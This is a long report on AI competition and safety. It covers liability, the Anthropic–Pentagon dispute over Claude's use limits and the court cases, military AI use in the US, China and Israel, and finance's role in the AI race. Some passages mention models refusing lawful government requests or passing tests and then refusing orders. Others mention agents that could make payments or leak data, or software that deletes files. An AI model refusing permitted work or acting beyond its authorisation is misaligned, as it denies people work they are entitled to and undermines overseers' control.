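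Anthropic apparently thinks the whole industry should wait at least four times as long as Anthropic is prepared to wait alone. Competition is the obvious explanation for the gap, and it fits Amodei's view that self-regulation isn't enough. It may not explain the entire gap, since Anthropic describes its voluntary measures as experiments and might lengthen them later.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the "race to the top" means setting an example others will copy, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is doing both, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

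That objection is strong because Amodei's account of how Anthropic's example spreads has little to do with having the best model. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few people. A company slightly behind the frontier could do the same if talented people still wanted to work there.

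### When safety pays

Hiring is one example of a more general argument that competition can reward caution. Businesses don't want software that deletes their files or attacks strangers, so a developer whose models behave well should win customers. Investors may not object to caution either. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the delay, though one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is very weak evidence.

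Liability can also make companies more careful. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, carelessness costs it money even when its customers don't notice. And because liability applies to every company under the same courts, a careful company doesn't have to worry that it alone is paying for precautions.

Liability is easy to add to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose a team that causes a disaster has to pay damages L, on the same scale where a successful AI is worth 1, and so loses more than the other teams. Overtaking is now less attractive, because the rival would have to cut its precautions and might have to pay the damages. The winner's safety rises from D/e to (D + L + DL)/(e + L), again up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier example with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, damages of 0.5 cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, even though the race is just as close and the teams dislike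 each other just as much.

Liability makes a company careful only if the company can pay for the damage it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that markets and liability are better at preventing small accidents and accidents that hurt a company's own customers. If a coding assistant ruins a customer's database, the customer can sue or switch to a competitor. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims won't be the developer's customers, and the damage may be far more than the company is worth. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. If the company caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 13%, so even perfect courts would leave it with much too little reason to be careful.

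Trout gives other reasons why competition might lead to too little safety. A developer pays the full cost of its safety research, but competitors can often use the results for free. An AI accident on the scale of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so a careful company could suffer for a competitor's mistake. Young industries also tend to attract overconfident founders.

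In his essay, Amodei takes a similar position on liability. He says that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they followed every regulation, but that liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they would own together. Each developer would then have a financial reason to check on the others, because it would help pay for their disasters. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea. He also warns that an insurer can make things worse if it doesn't supervise its customers properly, because insurance leaves them with less to lose. The requirement would also apply only to developers that the government imposing it could regulate.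 If the US imposed it, an American company would no longer have to worry about being undercut by an uninsured American rival, but it could still worry about a Chinese one.

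## What happens when militaries and intelligence agencies adopt commercial models

Governments can require AI companies to be careful, but they are also customers of those companies. Their armed forces sometimes want a model with fewer safeguards than the public version has. Besides the usual safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, a developer can write limits into a government's contract or decline to supply the next version of its model.

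Monitoring is usually the first method of control a supplier loses. Militaries do their most sensitive work on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, so a supplier generally can't see what its model is doing there. How well the other methods work became clearer in 2026, when Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

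The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The project used image-recognition software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google supplied some of the technology, and in 2018 thousands of its employees signed a protest letter. Google then said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

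Maven continued without Google. Its main supplier became the data-analysis company Palantir, which has a $1.3 billion contract for the current version, the Maven Smart System. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans.

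OpenAI removed its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its restrictions in 2025. That July, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet sued to obtain, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

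In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Google's Gemini came first and that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified work, much of it mundane, such as filling in travel forms. One official complained that a task took four hours on government systems but 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription.

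In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to build an "AI-first warfighting force" and ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A month later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told AI companies that the military wanted their models at every classification level. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that officials saw no need for company rules on top of US law.

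The Pentagon also plans to let companies train models on classified data. Until now, models on classified networks could read a secret report to answer a question but did not learn from it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train a copy of a model on classified material in an approved data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials want to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

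Training a commercial model on secret reports could leave traces of them in its weights, so the Pentagon would have to guard the model as closely as the reports. The training would also produce a military model that differs from the one the developer tested and sold to everyone else.

The armed forces are reorganising too. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal Pentagon memo called for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone efforts. The command would start operating by October 2027.

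### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in early 2026 it was the only model from the four companies on classified networks. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

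The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its remaining limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

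Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

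Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the Pentagon also offered terms that week that included some of Anthropic's own wording on surveillance and autonomy. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that relied on them up to six months. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

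Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei more contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's first argument is that voters choose the president, Congress makes the law and courts enforce it, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If one company can forbid a lawful use, another can forbid a different one, perhaps for worse reasons.

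Commanders also need tools that work when they expect them to. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), court records describe Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Making such a call would be awkward in the middle of an operation.

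Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful military uses. Weapons makers also use commercial software, so limits on Claude could affect what they build. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic had forbidden battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), a much longer list than the two uses in the court record.

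Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based the limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A developer is in a good position to know this because it trained and tested the model.

Anthropic also argues that the law permits too much. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and AI can search far more of those records than any team of analysts could. Amodei said existing surveillance law was not written with this in mind. The department that wants to use the model is also the first to decide whether the use is legal, often in secret.

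As for the veto, Amodei acknowledged that the military makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell something, as companies often do.

The Pentagon is right that a democracy shouldn't leave these rules to whichever company has the best model. But few US laws specifically address either use, so without Anthropic's limits the main restraint is often the Pentagon's own policy, which the next defence secretary can change.

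### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found no sign of that danger. Once the military installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or read the military's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

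The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's need for AI in wartime than to one company's finances, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The law in this case covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a system, so the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised work.

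Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts disagreed less about the facts than their rulings suggest. Anthropic can't change Claude inside a military network, as Lin found. But it trains every new version and could train the next one to refuse more, as Katsas feared. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, so the remaining danger is that a model passes the tests and then refuses an unusual but lawful order. Any developer's model could do that, even if the developer had accepted all the Pentagon's terms.

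The Pentagon's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with fear of Anthropic. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview that spring. Michael said Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar panel rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C.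 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The September ruling stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors using it in their defence work. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from buying it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, so other developers can see what they might lose by openly refusing the Pentagon.

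### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". The first version protected only "private information", and Axios pointed out that this would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to cover that data.

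Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI says its contracts forbid: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, that is one more limit than Anthropic wanted. But The Intercept reports that the agreement's wording allows any use the government considers legal. If so, the limits may add little to existing law. Outsiders can't check, because the government blacked out much of the contract.

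The records also contain a version of OpenAI's contract that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has produced the final text. Even if it was only a draft, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

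| Company | Limits it has described | What the released records show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | A 2025 prototype contract; it refused the follow-up deal for classified networks |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Company engineers may work alongside military units; the section on oversight is entirely blacked out |
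| Google and xAI | Neither answered The Intercept's questions about its contract | No oversight section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks |

Under all four 2025 contracts, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models, as well as selling software. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. These arrangements might give a developer some idea of how the military uses its model, but an engineer whose job is to help a combat unit use ChatGPT is poorly placed to police its use of the model.

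### Replacing Claude

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven suppliers as part of its effort to put more companies' products on its networks, including classified ones. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) names them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI. Michael has said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, since the leading model can change from month to month. That is a sensible reason to have several suppliers, but having several also means that no single supplier can put much pressure on the Pentagon by withdrawing.

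Removing Claude took longer than Hegseth had ordered. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). When the BBC asked about this, an official replied that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

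Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI had caused no operational problems (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells Maven, so he has a commercial reason to say this. Still, the Pentagon took roughly seven months, in wartime, to replace a model that the military had built deeply into its main intelligence platform. Anthropic could create difficulties for the Pentagon during those months, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from getting the same kind of help elsewhere.

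### Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven, which included Claude, helped choose them. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

One of the buildings hit that day was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier put the total at 168 or more. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July Trump said nobody would ever be able to say what happened, but officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say some staff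 knew within hours.

The Pentagon hasn't published that investigation, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, a wall separated the two, and satellite images showed a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, the database still listed the school as a military site.

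Several checks might have caught the mistake. The White House wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to review targets. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and they never reviewed the site. Officials also said that some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

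Palantir disputes that last point. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the company as saying it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar called the account of overreliance inaccurate and thought human error was likely, but deferred to the final report. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. There is no public evidence that Maven or Claude selected the school on its own. In June, Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike.

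People made the original error, but AI made it possible to plan so many strikes so quickly, so "humans, not AI" is too simple an explanation. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports Sankar's claim that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, which used to take 50 people two weeks. If those people worked 40-hour weeks, the labor per strike fell from four hours to about 14 seconds. A planner working at that pace won't notice a playground at the target, though other people may still check each one.

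Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and search for reasons to reject the target. This could be a very good use of AI, and the decision to build the tools suggests that the old process needed more checking, whoever was to blame.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Iran school strike was a war crime, though its report isn't binding. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the US military delayed a review of the intelligence involved.

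Anthropic's two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, would not have protected the school in Minab even if the Pentagon had accepted them, because they allowed the work Claude was doing. American commanders say people made the final decision on every target, so the strike was not fully autonomous, and it did not involve surveillance of Americans.

### China

A military that uses open-weight models doesn't need the developer's permission. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence banned military use. The company said the researchers had no authorisation and that the model was outdated, but it had no way to take the copy back. Within days, Meta changed its policy to let US national security agencies use Llama.

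Chinese forces now have good domestic models to choose from. In October 2025 Reuters described procurement notices, patents and research papers showing growing military interest in DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. The people making these claims have something to sell or publish, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the army had put all of the products into service, so the claims are better evidence of the Chinese military's interests than of its capabilities.

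No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused the army the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. One might have objected privately, but it would be in a weak position. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company there could hardly expect to win a lawsuit against the defence ministry. Supporters of the Pentagon can fairly point out that American limits on American models do not restrain China. But Chinese commanders have their own reasons for caution, because a model that misreads a radar signal endangers whoever relies on it.

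### Israel

Israel used both its own and commercial AI in the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that an army system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools that help analysts compare information.

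The Israeli military used commercial models for much of the work that supports targeting. The Associated Press found in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its earlier level by March 2024. Intelligence staff used the technology to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which they could then check against Israel's own targeting systems. A mistranslation could therefore affect a target list even if no commercial model chose the targets.

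In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the report and switched off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could do this because the unit was using Microsoft's own data centres. But Microsoft had learned of the problem from journalists, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

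Before signing a contract, a customer can insist that the vendor set no limits on use. Israel appears to have done so in anticipation of this kind of dispute. According to documents that the Guardian described in October 2025, its $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021, forbids the companies from restricting how the government uses their services, even if that use breaks their ordinary terms.

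### Europe's exemption

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general law on AI, but it exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act justifies it on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the better way to regulate weapons.

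The exemption depends on how people use a system. If a police force borrowed an army's surveillance software to look for ordinary criminals, the Act would apply to that use. A company that sells one product to both hospitals and armies must still follow the Act's rules for the hospitals' use. For purely military work, a European government and its supplier are bound only by national law, the laws of war and their contract.

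## What banks, trading firms and investors add to the race

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling shares on the Nasdaq exchange, about 400 times the maximum value of one of those contracts. Investors therefore have far more money than an army does to influence an AI company. Financial firms also use AI, and a few build it. One of China's best-known AI developers began inside a hedge fund.

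### How a hedge fund produced DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund founded by Liang Wenfeng in 2015, uses mathematical models to pick investments. According to *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek* (Baptista, 2025), it started running a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020. A year later it finished a second cluster, with about 10,000 A100s, for 1 billion yuan (roughly $138 million). High-Flyer already had these chips when the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022.

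In an interview with 于 (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang said that investing alone would have needed only a few chips and that the rest came from curiosity about what AI could do. He gave the interview after the purchase had started to look brilliant.

The engineers designed the second cluster for the AI models of 2021. They chose a cheaper version of the A100 because those models needed much less memory than large language models, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). Each machine did about 83% of the work of Nvidia's own version for 60% of the price. When large language models arrived, the engineers added faster links between pairs of chips, which let the trading firm's cluster train them.

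In 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue AGI and set up DeepSeek to do it. Liang had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted products quickly and a way to sell their stakes, while he wanted to do research first. High-Flyer instead funded DeepSeek from its own research budget, which it could afford to do. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) cites an estimate that High-Flyer may have earned more than $700 million in revenue in 2025.

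DeepSeek entered the race with a successful hedge fund's money, but it needed more to keep up. In June 2026 it took outside money for the first time, about $7.4 billion, because the cost of staying near the frontier had risen sharply (The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* (2026)). By October it had raised about $15 billion more, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, and was preparing to list its shares.

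DeepSeek now has the kind of investors Liang once avoided. Analysts quoted in NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding* (2026) wonder how DeepSeek will reconcile its low prices with the investors' demand for profit. Liang has told investors that he will keep developing open models and that research matters more to him than making money.

### Trading firms and their secrets

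Liang may not have needed 10,000 chips for trading, but other firms now want very large clusters for it. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, is spending more than $1 billion on five data centres in Finland, according to Hindustan Times' *The Billionaire Math Geek Who Turned AI Into a Money-Printing Machine*. The first opened in November 2026 with a capacity of 22.5 megawatts (ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026)). That is about 2% of the capacity of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

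Jane Street, an American trading firm, has promised about $6 billion to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and has bought $1 billion of its shares. 桦林舞王 (2026), in *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍*, puts Jane Street's net trading revenue in 2025 at $39.6 billion, more than eight times Anthropic's revenue that year. Hudson River Trading signed a deal in August 2026 to train its models on CoreWeave's chips (CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform*). Flow Traders, a Dutch firm, had signed one a month earlier (Verdict's *Flow Traders chooses CoreWeave to support AI and deep learning workloads*).

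These firms mostly train models to forecast prices. They compete with AI companies for chips and researchers, but they aren't trying to build general-purpose models like Claude. A firm with a large cluster and good engineers could start doing so, as the hedge fund High-Flyer did when it founded DeepSeek.

Trading rewards speed and secrecy. Suppose a model predicts that a $100 share will be worth $101 by evening. If only one firm knows this, it can buy at close to $100 and make nearly a dollar a share, but if ten firms know, they bid the price up to $101 almost immediately and nobody makes much. A firm therefore has to act on a discovery before its rivals make the same one, and keep it secret from them. Even its own orders reveal some information, because a large purchase moves the price.

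For years, electronic traders competed to build the fastest microwave links, which saved them thousandths of a second. Physical limits leave little more time to save, so traders now compete on prediction.

Unlike an AI company, a trading firm doesn't have to show people its model to make money from it. Charles Martinez, who runs academic outreach for the trading firm G-Research, says in The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* that recruits who join OpenAI can talk about their work, while his can only say, "I did something, but I can't tell you". Such firms typically pay new machine-learning PhDs $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year. They also fund a lot of university research, but G-Research doesn't expect the work it sponsors to be useful in finance, so outsiders who read it can learn little about how the firm trades.

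This secrecy is reasonable for each firm, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether many firms have built systems that will make the same mistake.

### What banks use AI for

Most banks use AI for more routine tasks. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were using AI agents, which can plan and carry out jobs with little supervision. Over half of those users were still piloting them. Financial firms use agents to detect fraud, answer customers and do back-office work.

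An AI agent that can do back-office jobs may also be able to make payments or leak data. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that watches for risks to the financial system, published nonbinding draft guidance on these risks. The FSB wants firms to limit what agents can do and to have a person approve risky actions, such as payments above a certain size. It also suggests adapting personnel rules to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

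### Do investors make companies release models sooner?

Some of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared its concerns about AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million in the company in 2021. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Bankman-Fried and Amodei were both concerned about powerful AI. FTX collapsed in 2022, and Bankman-Fried is now in prison for fraud. In 2024 FTX's administrators sold the shares to repay customers. Jane Street bought some of them for nearly $100 million, and by June 2026 its stake had grown more than fiftyfold on paper.

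Anthropic now needs far more money than a few sympathetic backers can provide. By the end of September 2026 it had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its revenue for the quarter ending that month was $16.96 billion. At that rate, the commitments would take up about 13 years of revenue, even if the company spent nothing on anything else.

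So revenue has to grow quickly. Anthropic's bills are mostly fixed, while customers pay for what they use, and the company warned investors that slow growth could raise the risk of defaulting on its financing (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one set of contracts, with SpaceX's AI company, costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available. That comes to about $4.3 billion over six weeks, the length of Anthropic's November delay. Anthropic owes this money whether or not there is a delay, though a delay doesn't waste all of it because the company can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

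OpenAI hurried to raise money from investors before Anthropic's listing and told them that its growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets* reports that Anthropic's investors had wanted it to list before OpenAI.

Safety work competes for the same money. Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety. It had earlier said that safety took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). The company also acknowledged that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A prospectus lists everything that could go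 wrong, partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that this has happened.

There is also decent evidence that investors don't control release dates. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown two months before Anthropic's listing (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), which would be odd if he expected investors to punish the company for it. That same month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and Altman signalled that the company wouldn't go public while safety risks were mounting (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*). Anthropic announced its November delay only 11 days after its shares began trading.

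It seems clear that investors pay for growth, which depends heavily on new models. But there is no public evidence that investors made any company release a particular model before it was ready. If pressure to release models early becomes serious, it will probably come more from debt and long computing contracts than from shareholders, because a company that misses a payment may lose its chips, which is a greater threat than unhappy shareholders selling their shares.

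Financial markets may also make it harder for governments to sign an agreement to slow AI development, even if they think it wise. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, describes how AI-related borrowing is rising rapidly and share indices depend increasingly on a few AI companies. A government that ordered a long pause in AI development might therefore cut the value of its voters' pensions.

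### When automated traders react to each other

On 6 May 2010 American share indices, already down that day, dropped another 5–6% in minutes and then recovered almost as fast. According to a joint report by US regulators that September, this "flash crash" began when an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

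High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster. For example, if such trading raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's sales would rise from 900 a minute to 4,500, although nobody new wanted to own the contracts. The slide in the futures market stopped after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

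None of this required sophisticated AI. A better program might have detected the price collapse, but a market full of better programs could still produce feedback that none of their designers had tested for.

Another danger is that many firms make the same bet. In July 2026 Chinese shares fell sharply, and quantitative funds fell with them. One of High-Flyer's funds lost 15.7% in a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026). HanTak, another Chinese fund manager, told its investors that the signals its models relied on usually offset one another but had all turned down at once, which made the sell-off worse. Only 4% of more than 1,300 quantitative products made money in July (中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026)).

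This is a weaker example of AI systems failing together than it looks. The index that High-Flyer's fund tries to beat fell by more than 12% that week, so most of the loss came from owning Chinese shares at a bad time. HanTak also had an obvious reason to blame unusual conditions. At most, similar models seem to have made a bad month somewhat worse.

Banks could also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. Suppose ten banks each use a different fraud detector, and each detector breaks down one day in a hundred. When a detector breaks down, one bank has a problem and the other nine can help contain it. If all ten use the same detector, then on one day in a hundred none of them is checking for fraud.

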